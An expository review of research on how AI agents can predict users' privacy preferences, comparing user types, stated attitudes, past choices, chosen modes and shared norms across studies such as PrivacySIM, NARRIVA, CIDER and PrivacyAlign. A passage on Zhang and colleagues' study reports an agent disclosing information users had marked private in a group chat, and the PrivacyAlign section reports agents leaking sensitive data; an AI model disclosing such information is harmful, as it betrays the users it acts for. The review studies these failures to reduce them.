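A developer can give an agent a user's type, the user's stated views on privacy in general, or a record of what the user has accepted and refused before. No published study appears to have compared all three on the same people and questions, but in separate studies, past choices predict new ones much better than the other two do. The size of this advantage depends on how closely a new request resembles the old ones.

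### Further tests of a type label

In Tu and colleagues' main test on Hacker News, a persona label produced about half of their full method's improvement. The score, averaged over the privacy concerns, combines precision (when the model's comment raises a concern, how often the user's real comment does too) and recall (when the real comment raises it, how often the model's does):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

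The team repeated the comparison with a newer model, on a single discussion of Apple's plan to scan users' photos for child abuse material, and on comments from an interview study:

| Test | Nothing about the user | Persona label | Retrieved comments | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker News | 0.335 | 0.403 | 0.449 | 0.473 |
| Hacker News, newer model | 0.389 | 0.412 | 0.426 | 0.467 |
| Apple discussion | 0.330 | 0.339 | 0.435 | 0.453 |
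| Interviews | 0.413 | 0.409 | 0.435 | 0.469 |

The label's advantage shrank from 0.068 to 0.023 with the newer model and to 0.009 in the Apple discussion, and it disappeared in the interviews. These smaller differences are within the variation between runs. The Apple discussion is the closest to an agent's problem, because 75 people were reacting to the same proposal and a model could tell them apart only by knowing something about each person. The user's own comments helped a good deal in that discussion, while the label hardly helped.

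A model inferred each label from the user's past comments, as in the main test, so these results don't show how well a type assigned by a survey would do.

A person's comments may be less useful for predicting their reactions on other subjects. When the full method used only a person's comments about AI to predict their reactions to stories about online shopping and health care, it scored about 0.41 on each. Tu and colleagues don't report how a model without any history scored on those stories, so it is unclear how much the comments helped.

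### What attitudes add in PrivacySIM

*PrivacySIM* tests a fuller description than a label. It takes 200 people from each of five published studies, with seven questions per person in one study and ten in the others, which makes 9,400 answers. The studies asked:

- how acceptable it is for others to see mental health or medical information from a chatbot consultation;
- whether a future AI assistant may share particular data with particular apps;
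- whether a described use of someone's ChatGPT history is appropriate;
- how often people give chatbots ten kinds of personal information;
- how people feel about chatbots that can read their group chats.

Nine models tried to predict the answers from different parts of each person's record. An answer counts as correct if:

|predicted answer − real answer| ≤ 0.15 × length of the scale

On the four- and five-point scales used in four of the studies, a prediction counts as correct only if it matches the answer exactly. On the 0 to 100 scale in the ChatGPT study, it can be off by up to 15 points. Random guessing would score about 23 percent on average.

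With no description of the person, the models averaged about 35.3 percent accuracy. Adding stated privacy attitudes and experience with AI raised the average to 38.6 percent across eight of the models. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 40.4 percent. Demographic details alone made almost no difference.

Attitudes alone often did slightly worse than experience alone. With Gemini 3 Flash, for example, accuracy was 37.1 percent with no description, 38.6 with attitudes, 39.3 with experience and 40.3 with both. *PrivacySIM* attributes this to the privacy paradox, but the contents of the two sections may be a simpler explanation. In the health study, the "experience" section includes whether the person had given the chatbot personal information and why, which is a past choice about disclosure. In the group chat study, the "attitudes" are beliefs about which messages a chatbot can read, which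 are weak evidence of whether the person minds.

Nothing in the study suggests that model capability was the main limit, though more capable models have come out since. Raising GPT-5.4's reasoning effort from low to medium improved its accuracy from 38.8 to 39.3 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the smaller Gemini 3 Flash by 0.1 percentage points. Asking models to reason with established theories of privacy decisions, such as weighing costs against benefits, didn't help either. These descriptions may contain too little information about the decisions in question for a better model to make much difference.

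### What the strict scoring hides

With a prediction accuracy of 40 percent, an agent could still make the wrong decision less than 60 percent of the time, because some wrong predictions don't change the decision. If a user answers "somewhat unacceptable" and the model predicts "completely unacceptable", the prediction counts as wrong, but an agent would withhold the data in either case.

The researchers also scored Gemini 3.1 Pro more leniently:

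| Largest error allowed | No description | Attitudes and experience |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of the scale | 36.3% | 40.4% |
| 25% of the scale | 62.3% | 62.7% |
| 50% of the scale | 85.9% | 83.9% |

When errors of up to 25 percent of the scale are allowed, neighboring answers on the five-point scales count as correct, and the benefit of the description almost disappears. The model was also wrong by more than half the scale slightly more often with the description (16.1 percent of the time) than without it (14.1 percent). This is probably because the model gives moderate answers without a description, and those are seldom far off. With a description, it picks answers nearer one end of the scale, so it gets more exactly right and a few more badly wrong. For an agent, the large errors matter more, because an agent that predicts "always share" for someone who would never share will disclose information,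 and the user can't undo that.

Another comparison suggests that other people's answers would have been more useful than the user's attitudes. Always predicting the most common answer to each question would be right 48.8 percent of the time, 8.4 points more than Gemini 3.1 Pro with attitudes and experience. However, the most common answers were calculated from everyone's answers, including those of the person being predicted, while the language models were given none. Including that person's answer inflates the score if only a few people answered the question, but it hardly matters if hundreds did.

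The gap was smallest in the two studies that gave everyone identical questions, at 2.7 points for what people tell chatbots and 1 point for group chats. It was 11 to 14 points in the other three. Differences in the questions may partly explain the larger gaps, or the models may have estimated less accurately what most people consider acceptable in those situations. Even where the gap was small, a description of the individual predicted choices no better than the majority's view did. This fits the finding in *PRISM-X* that most of the benefit of tuning came from pooled preferences.

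### Who gains from a description

*PrivacySIM* also sorted its users into five groups inspired by Dupree and colleagues' personas. The researchers averaged each person's answers into a score for privacy concern and another for experience with AI, compared both with the averages in the person's own study, and assigned the person to the nearest of five preset points. The accuracies below are averages over four leading models:

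| Privacy concern | AI experience | Users | No description | Attitudes and experience | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 161 | 33.9% | 37.3% | 3.4 |
| High | Middling | 226 | 33.9% | 42.4% | 8.5 |
| Middling | Middling | 187 | 39.9% | 41.5% | 1.6 |
| Low | High | 221 | 35.4% | 36.5% | 1.1 |
| Low | Low | 205 | 36.0% | 39.3% | 3.3 |

Without a description of the person, models tend to answer as an average person would, so they do best on people with middling scores. Concerned people are more restrictive than average, and telling the model about their concern corrects some of its mistakes. The gain averages 6.4 points across the two highly concerned groups and 2.0 points for everyone else. This is the best evidence in the study for something like a "fundamentalist" label, although the models saw people's full answers, not a label.

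The choices of people with a lot of AI experience were the hardest to predict, whether or not they were concerned about privacy. The researchers suspect that models treat heavy AI use as a sign that someone is willing to share data with AI. They could test this by removing the experience answers from these users' descriptions and checking whether accuracy improves. The group with low concern and high experience corresponds to the lazy expert, whose wishes are also hard to infer from the persona itself.

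Small differences between the groups mean little because the five studies varied widely in difficulty, from 29 percent accuracy on health questions to 52 percent on what people tell chatbots. A group with slightly more people from an easy study would therefore look more predictable. The extremes were more stable. When the researchers moved the preset points, concerned users with middling experience still gained the most, and unconcerned users with high experience still had the lowest accuracy.

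### How NARRIVA writes a persona

NARRIVA, the system that Fawaz and colleagues built, can write a persona from attitudes, past choices or both. It works in rounds:

1. A model reads a person's survey answers and writes five candidate personas, each a short text explaining the logic behind the answers.
2. A second model uses each candidate to predict the same answers, and the system keeps the candidate that gets the most right.
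3. A third model lists the winner's mistakes and suggests how to make it shorter and more general.
4. The first model writes five corrected versions, and the process repeats for up to three rounds or until a persona gets every answer right.

The team measured accuracy on questions it had set aside at the start, because a persona that merely memorized the answers would do well in step 2. Most of the improvement came within two rounds.

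The team tested NARRIVA on five surveys. One asked 1,737 people when a smart-home assistant may share their data, another asked 830 people about biometric data, and three were general privacy surveys by the Pew Research Center. The personas predicted answers about as well as the raw survey records did, although they were 82 to 95 percent shorter. An average smart-home record shrank from 8,920 tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) to 431. The summaries evidently lost little predictive information, and a user can check a page of text much more easily than a log of 130 answers.

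### Past choices against attitudes

Fawaz and colleagues then sorted the questions into attitudes and behavior, wrote personas from one kind or the other in a single round, and predicted answers about behavior:

| Persona written from | Smart-home survey | Biometrics survey |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioral answers | 87% (about 116 answers) | 63% (12 answers) |
| Attitude answers | 67% (16 answers) | 50% (62 answers) |

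In the smart-home survey, the behavioral personas drew on seven times as many answers as the attitude personas, which could explain why they did better. But in the biometrics survey, the attitude personas drew on five times as many answers and still did worse. Some of the attitude questions asked how risky people thought it was to share each of 15 kinds of biometric data, and the behavioral questions asked how willing they were to share the same 15 kinds. The compatibility principle would predict a strong link between the two sets of answers. The link can fail, though, as in one persona of a woman who would share her fingerprints despite seeing high risks, but not her voice print despite seeing its usefulness.

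In a sample of 5,000 answers that Flemings and colleagues drew from the same smart-home survey, people found 65 percent of the requests unacceptable, so an agent that refused everything would have been right about 65 percent of the time. Sixteen answers about privacy and security attitudes seem to have raised this by only about two percentage points, to 67 percent, while past answers about sharing removed well over half of the remaining errors.

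Some scores are also high because most people gave the same answer. NARRIVA correctly predicted 50 of 54 answers to a smart-home request to share thermostat history with an entertainment app, but 47 of the 54 people had refused. A request to share sleeping hours with a fitness app divides people who want health advice from those who consider sleep private, and NARRIVA predicted only 41 of 58 answers (71 percent) correctly.

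Accuracy also varied greatly between individuals. Fawaz and colleagues compared the 60 most and 60 least predictable personas from each survey. With a model's help, they found that predictable people tended to follow firm rules, such as never sharing their location, while the others made exceptions or gave neutral answers. One hard-to-predict persona was "neither deeply bothered by data collection nor entirely unconcerned", which is also a good description of a privacy pragmatist. Some of the people personalization worked worst for in the ETH Zurich study had also written balanced statements.

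### How similar the old requests have to be

The test was easy for the behavioral personas in one respect. Every smart-home question is about whether the assistant may share some data with some recipient, so a typical test question differs in only a detail or two from one of the hundred or so earlier questions. An agent's next request may differ much more from earlier ones.

Flemings and colleagues' results show how much this matters. They gave models 60 of a person's smart-home decisions and asked them to predict ten more. Their published scores imply the following accuracies for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

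| What the model had to go on | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 67% |
| A list of general privacy norms | 66% |
| 60 past decisions | 88% |
| 60 past decisions, where a close precedent settled the new request | 92% |
| 60 past decisions, where none did | 75% |

A close precedent here is a past decision on a request that differs from the new one in at most one feature, such as the recipient. It settles the new request if, for example, the user has already let a less trusted person see the same data. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed much the same pattern. About a quarter of the requests had either no precedent that settled them or conflicting precedents. Such requests are probably more common in real life than in a survey that repeats one format.

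A common mistake was treating different recipients as alike. One model inferred that a user who shares contacts with parents and close friends would also share them with housemates. People also contradicted themselves. One refused to share bank details with a finance service for making payments, then agreed to share them with the same service when no purpose was given. No method that relies on past choices can predict the second answer from the first.

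In *CIDER*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a harder test, predicting people's decisions in new situations. Each of 169 participants saw some of 60 situations in which someone shares sensitive information in a way that breaks a privacy norm. For each situation, participants accepted or rejected nine versions of the message, ranging from vague and anonymous to detailed and fully identified. Almost exactly half of the 14,850 judgments were acceptances, so always giving the same answer would be right only about half the time.

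GPT-5.4, the best model, correctly predicted 72.5 percent of a person's judgments in a new situation when given their 54 judgments from six earlier ones. Its accuracy was about 65.4 percent with one earlier situation, and going from four to six added only 1.4 points. Across the 12 models tested, including a person's history improved accuracy by up to 11.4 points. Past choices therefore help predict choices in new situations, but accuracy is far below the 92 percent possible with close precedents.

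GPT-5.4 could apparently predict fairly well from how much detail a person tolerates, without knowing what the earlier information was about. It lost only 3.8 points when the team replaced the text of the earlier situations and messages with labels for how detailed and how identifiable each message was. For example, a user who rejects detailed, identifying messages would probably want the clinic's name left out of an email to a client, even if no earlier choice involved a clinic.

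Higher accuracy can also come with more disclosures that the user would have refused. Of the models in *CIDER*, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 reduced wrongful disclosures and wrongful refusals in a balanced way. A developer should therefore count the two kinds of error separately before giving an agent a user's history.

### Surveys from 2014 to 2023

A record of past choices may also become outdated faster than attitudes do. Fawaz and colleagues used personas written from one Pew survey to predict answers to behavioral questions in a later one. The scores below are 1 minus the total variation distance, so 1 means the predicted and real shares of each answer are the same. The scores in parentheses are for personas written from the later survey.

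| Personas from | Predicted survey | Written from attitudes | Written from behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 2019 | 0.77 (0.78) | 0.72 (0.82) |
| 2014 | 2023 | 0.81 (0.74) | 0.68 (0.78) |
| 2019 | 2023 | 0.73 (0.74) | 0.78 (0.78) |

Behavioral personas from 2019 worked as well in 2023 as new ones, but those from 2014 did clearly worse in both later surveys. Attitude personas from 2014 lost almost nothing by 2019 and did better than new ones in 2023. Fawaz and colleagues conclude that behavior changes with technology while attitudes reflect more lasting values. They suggest basing personas on attitudes and updating them regularly with recent choices.

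The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests. The 2014 behavioral personas were built from four or five answers each, compared with 37 for the attitude personas, which may be why they transferred badly. But they matched the remaining behavioral questions in the 2014 survey well, at about 0.81, so lack of data is probably not the whole explanation. It is also hard to see why attitudes from 2014 should predict 2023 better than attitudes from 2023 do, unless chance or the choice of questions played a part.

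These scores also describe populations. Personas written only from demographic details scored 0.74 for 2019 and 0.72 for 2023 after one round of refinement, not far behind the attitude personas, even though demographics reveal little about what an individual wants. Nobody followed the same people from one survey to the next, so the table can't show how long a user's past choices remain a good guide to later ones.

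### Answers in place of actions

Researchers observed almost none of the "behavior" in these studies. Fawaz and colleagues count both self-reported actions and intended decisions as behavior. In the smart-home survey, people rated how acceptable it would be for an assistant to share their data. Of the five studies in *PrivacySIM*, only the one on what people tell chatbots is mainly about past actions, which participants reported from memory.

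Testing predictions on answers from the same survey probably exaggerates the advantage of past choices. People who tend to choose "acceptable" will do so on both the earlier and later questions, and someone who starts a survey in a suspicious mood will usually still be in it twenty minutes later. An agent, however, would have to predict a decision made weeks later, with real data and a real recipient. Flemings and colleagues know of no public dataset that follows people's privacy preferences over time.

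*BehaviorBench* (2026) tests models on real decisions. It reconstructs the histories of pseudonymous users from public blockchain records and has models predict what they did next. Personalization helped, but how much depended on the method, and the ranking of models changed with the task and the measure. The decisions weren't about sharing personal information, so the results are only indirect evidence about privacy choices. A closer test would record which requests people approve and refuse on their own phones for a few months, then have models predict their decisions in the following month.

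Using real choices would bring back the problem that some users tap "allow" in a hurry. Fawaz and colleagues propose that the agent point out conflicts between past choices and ask the user about them. This would help when a user shares her contacts with one app and refuses another for no clear reason, but not when she has tapped "allow" every time because nobody told her about the advertising.

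## When a coarse type is worth using

A record of someone's past choices predicts their next one much better than a type does, but a new user has no record. A type might help the agent answer that user's first request, but even a correct type is useless if the agent would do the same thing without it.

### What knowing a type is worth

Decision theorists value information by how much better someone can act with it. For user types, this is the expected result when the agent picks the best act for each type, minus the result of the best single act for everyone:

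*V* = Σ *p*(*t*) × max over *a* of *U*(*a*, *t*) − max over *a* of Σ *p*(*t*) × *U*(*a*, *t*)

Both sums run over the types. *p*(*t*) is the share of users who belong to type *t*, and *U*(*a*, *t*) is the average result of act *a* for them. Suppose an app asks for users' locations, and the agent can share or refuse. The figures are invented:

| Type | Share of users | Want to share | Best act | How often it is right |
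|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamentalist | 49% | 40% | Refuse | 60% |
| Pragmatist | 40% | 50% | Either | 50% |
| Unconcerned | 11% | 60% | Share | 60% |

Overall, 46.2 percent of users want to share, so refusing everyone is right 53.8 percent of the time. Acting by type is right 56 percent of the time (0.49 × 0.6 + 0.40 × 0.5 + 0.11 × 0.6), so knowing everyone's type improves accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The example is fairly favorable to using types, because they explain about 1.8 percent of the variance in what these users want. That is close to the 2 percent that Woodruff and colleagues observed, and most of that 2 percent was probably chance.

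This calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad. Suppose instead that a wrongful disclosure is three times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If a user wants to share with probability *p*, the expected harm is 3 × (1 − *p*) from sharing and *p* from refusing, so sharing is better only if *p* is above 75 percent. No type has a *p* that high, so the agent should refuse for everyone, and the label doesn't help. If the agent shared for the unconcerned anyway because their label sounds permissive, the average harm per request would rise from the equivalent of 0.462 wrongful refusals to 0.528.

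If a wrongful disclosure is *c* times as bad as a wrongful refusal, sharing is the better choice when the probability that the user would approve is above *c* / (1 + *c*). In the example, the type affects the decision only when this threshold is between 40 and 60 percent, so *c* must be between about 0.67 and 1.5. Types are therefore more likely to be useful for analytics cookies than for medical details.

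In the smart-device survey by Romare and colleagues, participants also said whether they would run apps that shared various kinds of data with various recipients. The "basic privacy" cluster was the most willing, but its acceptance rate did not exceed 35 percent for any kind of data, recipient or purpose. In the "high privacy" cluster, the rate was below 20 percent. An agent that knew only one of these features should refuse to share data for users in every cluster, unless a wrongful refusal were nearly twice as bad as a wrongful disclosure. Some combinations of features might be accepted often enough in the basic cluster to justify sharing.

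A type can still be useful if the agent can ask the user for permission. Suppose a wrongful refusal counts as a loss of 1, a wrongful disclosure again counts as 3, and an interruption counts as 0.45. Over 100 requests, the total loss is 46.2 if the agent refuses for everyone, 45 if it asks everyone, and about 42.6 if it refuses for fundamentalists and asks the rest. Knowing the type never justifies sharing without permission here, but it helps the agent decide whom to interrupt.

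### The best case for types

An average gain of 2.2 points can come from a large gain for a few people. In the first version of the example, only the unconcerned benefit, because the agent is right for them 60 percent of the time instead of 40. A default that suits most people can serve a minority badly, and a type is an easy way to find that minority. In *PrivacySIM*, for instance, highly concerned users gained the most from a description of their attitudes and experience.

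New users are the most promising case for a coarse type because the alternatives are weak. Flemings and colleagues didn't test their method on people with no past decisions. They suggest that an agent could fall back on general norms, but this can be unreliable. When they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a list of norms drawn from participants' overall answers to a survey about sharing student data, its F1 score for identifying what individuals would refuse rose from 0.62 to 0.72, but its score for what they would approve fell from 0.60 to 0.39. A type might do better, but nobody has shown this.

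Types also require little data. Three survey answers reveal far less about a person than months of decisions, because a log of refusals shows what someone wants to hide. People can also read a label and object to it, which fits with *PRISM-X* participants preferring methods that ask them. But users can correct a label only if they know what the agent will do with it. Someone might accept the label "pragmatist" and then be shocked when the agent mentions a medical appointment to a client.

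### Types the agent infers and modes the user picks

A developer could offer types as settings instead. Suppose an agent has a "strict" mode, in which it shares only what a task requires and asks before mentioning anything about health. A user who picks this mode knowing what it does has given an instruction, and the agent should follow it even if a survey classifies her as unconcerned. This holds whether or not people who pick "strict" resemble one another or the mode predicts their other choices.

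A user's choice of mode is a meaningful instruction only if she understands what the mode does. Someone who leaves the default mode on without reading about it has given hardly any instruction. A developer could test understanding by showing users ten requests, asking what the agent would do in their chosen mode, and counting the correct answers. Users would probably do badly if the mode had a vague name such as "balanced".

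The agent also has to obey the mode, and users may not notice when it doesn't. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, had 450 people provide personal information and mark what they wanted to keep from the others in a group chat. An agent then spoke for them in the chat. When the agent could read everything, it revealed marked information, but only 62.7 percent of participants noticed. Participants whose agent could read only the unmarked items reported less concern about privacy and more trust. A developer who offers a strict mode should enforce it the same way, by keeping the data out of the model's prompt.

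### Profiles built from views on app permissions

In *Modeling Users' Mobile App Privacy Preferences*, Lin, Liu and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University (2014) looked for more useful types by asking about the decisions themselves. They analyzed apps' code to find out why the apps requested each permission, for example to provide a core function or to share data with advertisers. They then grouped people by how comfortable they were with these purposes, and found that a few profiles captured people's varied preferences well.

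In *Follow My Recommendations*, Liu, Andersen and colleagues tested profiles on 72 people's own phones in 2016. Their assistant asked each user a few questions, matched them to a profile of like-minded people, and recommended settings. Users adopted 78.7 percent of the recommendations. Daily reminders then encouraged them to review their settings, and they changed only 5.1 percent of those they had adopted. The low rate of changes is stronger evidence that the recommendations suited users than the adoption rate is, because people often accept a recommendation without much thought. But users who trusted the assistant may have stopped looking for its mistakes.

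In *The Best of Both Worlds*, Smullen, Feng and colleagues (2020) measured accuracy more directly. They asked 994 Android users whether six apps should have access to their contacts, location and calendar, first without a stated purpose and then for the app's own functions, for advertising and for unspecified purposes. They left out the standard questionnaire on general privacy concern because it had not been a significant predictor in earlier work.

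The team divided people into between 2 and 40 profiles. A new user answers a short series of questions, each depending on the last answer, and gets a profile. The profile recommends allowing or denying a request only if at least 80 percent of its members agree, and otherwise the phone asks the user. Accuracy was between about 75 and 90 percent, but the formula counts every question as a success:

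accuracy = (correct recommendations + questions to the user) / all requests

If the phone asked the user about 30 of 100 requests and asking counted as correct, 85 percent accuracy would mean that only 55 of its 70 recommendations (79 percent) were correct.

Stating the purpose made the profiles slightly more accurate and reduced the number of questions. When no purpose was stated, people answered much as they did when the app needed the data for its own functions. They answered very differently when the purpose was advertising. The user who shared her contacts to find friends also assumed the app needed the data for its own functions, and no profile built from such answers could correct that assumption.

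### A few good questions

An agent can ask each user directly instead of relying on a profile. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, which finds a reply that suits a user by having them compare pairs of replies. It represents the user's taste as weights on the features of a reply. Each choice rules out every set of weights that would have favored the other reply. For the next comparison, UserAlign pairs its best guess with the reply that could still beat it by the most under the remaining weights.

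In a test with 960 people, half compared images and half compared replies to a question about food, such as what to cook for dinner. When people in the food group followed their own tastes, they preferred UserAlign's final pick to the model's default reply 79 percent of the time after five comparisons and 86 percent after ten. When the pairs to compare were chosen at random, the figures were 73 and 77 percent. People preferred a reply picked without any comparisons to the default 44 percent of the time. Asking for comparisons therefore helped more than UserAlign's method of choosing the pairs.

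An agent could use the same method for privacy by showing a user two replies to a client, one that mentions a medical appointment and one that gives no reason. But each UserAlign session dealt with only one question, while an agent would have to apply privacy answers to many later requests. UserAlign also assumes that people answer consistently, so one careless answer can rule out what they want. A developer should at least avoid questions that nearly everyone answers the same way. A yes-or-no question that splits users evenly yields 1 bit of information, while one that 95 percent answer the same way yields only 0.29 bits.

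### Earlier decisions that settle new ones

With a record of decisions, an agent can reason from precedent. Flemings and colleagues built a system called ARIEL to do this. A language model first ranks kinds of data by how sensitive they seem to the user, recipients by how much the user trusts them, and so on. ARIEL then compares a new request with earlier ones that differ in at most one feature, using two rules:

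- If the user approved a request, they would also approve one that is equally or less sensitive.
- If the user refused a request, they would also refuse one that is equally or more sensitive.

For example, someone who let a bank have their full Social Security number to open an account would also let it have part of the number for the same purpose. If precedents conflict, ARIEL follows the majority. If there is a tie or no precedent applies, it asks the user.

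With Gemini 2.5 Pro, ARIEL returned about a quarter of smart-home requests and 44 percent of student-data requests to the user. On the smart-home requests it decided itself, it was hardly more accurate than Gemini was when given the user's past decisions, so its advantage there came almost entirely from selecting which requests to return. On student data, the rules themselves raised accuracy slightly, from 83 to 86 percent. They also let users trace each decision to a precedent, which is hard to do with a model's own reasoning.

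ARIEL is less useful for new users. With 20 past decisions instead of 60, it remained fairly accurate but settled far fewer requests. Half of the 20 errors the team examined came from faulty rankings, typically because a recipient such as a housemate appeared only once or twice in the user's record.

Reasoning from less structured records is harder. *CUPID* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 756 invented histories of people working with a chatbot. In one, a researcher wants a paper to focus on classical methods when writing with one colleague and on computational methods when writing with another. No model exceeded 50 percent precision or 65 percent recall in inferring the preference that applied to a new request. The models dated from early 2025 or before, and larger ones did better, so current models may perform much better.

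An agent can also decide when to ask for approval without knowing anything about the user's preferences. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, one version of the agent asked only when a second model detected sensitive information in a message. Users of this version felt more in control than those who had to approve every message. They also noticed leaks slightly more often (68 percent compared with 62), but with about 150 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The second model rarely raised a false alarm but missed about one in six messages that contained a leak.

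### Training on shared norms

A developer can also teach a model what most people consider proper, which requires nothing from the user. In *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026), 599 people compared pairs of agents' replies in 1,350 invented scenarios. They marked whether each reply leaked sensitive information or left out something the task needed, and explained their judgments.

The team used these judgments to train small models. For each training scenario, a model wrote four replies, and a frozen copy of it compared them after reading what people had said about other replies in the same scenario. The model then learned to favor the better ones. A penalty for very short replies kept it from avoiding leaks by saying almost nothing. Two other language models, which also saw people's judgments, scored the results on 200 new scenarios:

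| Model | Leaked something | Left something out | Did neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, before training | 56.1% | 53.4% | 19.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-4B, after training | 28.6% | 51.2% | 32.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 23.3% | 18.3% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with a prompt about privacy | 14.5% | 17.5% | 70.7% |

Training halved the small model's leaks without making it leave out more, although two-thirds of its replies still had at least one fault. GPT-5.5 improved with only a general prompt about privacy. These gains are much larger than any that researchers have shown from user types, and they suggest that many leaks have little to do with differences between users.

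But shared norms can't satisfy everyone. Two annotators judging whether a reply leaked something agreed 78.4 percent of the time. A model that always sided with the majority would therefore match an individual annotator between about 78 and 88 percent of the time, depending on how the disagreements are spread across replies. Some of the disagreement comes from careless or mistaken answers, and personalization could at best capture the rest.

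The methods differ at least as much in what they demand of users and how they fail as in accuracy:

| Method | Work for the user | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Survey type | A few questions, once | The agent acts on a difference that hardly exists |
| Chosen mode | Reading the options and picking one | The user misunderstands the mode |
| Permission profile | A few questions, then more where the profile's members disagree | The user accepts poor recommendations out of habit |
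| Pairwise comparisons | Five to ten choices for a single question | The answers don't carry over to other requests |
| Past decisions | Dozens of decisions, then frequent questions | The record is contradictory, outdated or stolen |
| Shared norms | None | The agent fails users who differ from the majority |

### A type as a first guess

These methods can work together. An agent could start from shared norms, adjust them slightly for the user's type, and rely on the user's own decisions as they accumulate. A simple formula for the last step estimates how likely the user is to share:

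estimate = (*n* × *m* + *s*) / (*n* + *k*)

Here *m* is the average for the user's type, *s* is the number of times the user has shared in *k* similar requests, and *n* is the number of decisions the type is worth as evidence. *n* should be smaller when people of the same type differ more from one another.

Suppose *n* is 4, and the starting estimates are 60 percent for an unconcerned user and 40 percent for a fundamentalist. If each then shares in two of their first ten requests, the estimates fall to 31 and 26 percent, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to about 6. The type counts for half of the estimate after four decisions and a tenth after 36. It stays useful longer for unfamiliar requests, because fifty decisions about location are weak evidence of what someone wants done with medical records.

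A label in a prompt has no such built-in limit. Because models tend to exaggerate what a label implies, a developer should calculate the estimate outside the model, or at least delete the label after the first several decisions.

In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a similar progression from population to individual. They first trained an assistant on interactions with 1,000 simulated people, to capture roughly how preferences about timing, initiative and tone vary. The assistant then adapted to each real user through small adjustments to the model's internal activity, based on simple feedback. The 34 people in their study tended to prefer the personalized replies, and their trust and satisfaction grew over several sessions.

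That assistant mostly had to learn when and how to offer help, and a user can dismiss a badly timed reminder. An agent that handles personal data needs a more cautious start. Until it has evidence from the user, it should let a type influence whether it refuses or asks, but it should not make a disclosure the user can't take back based on the type alone.
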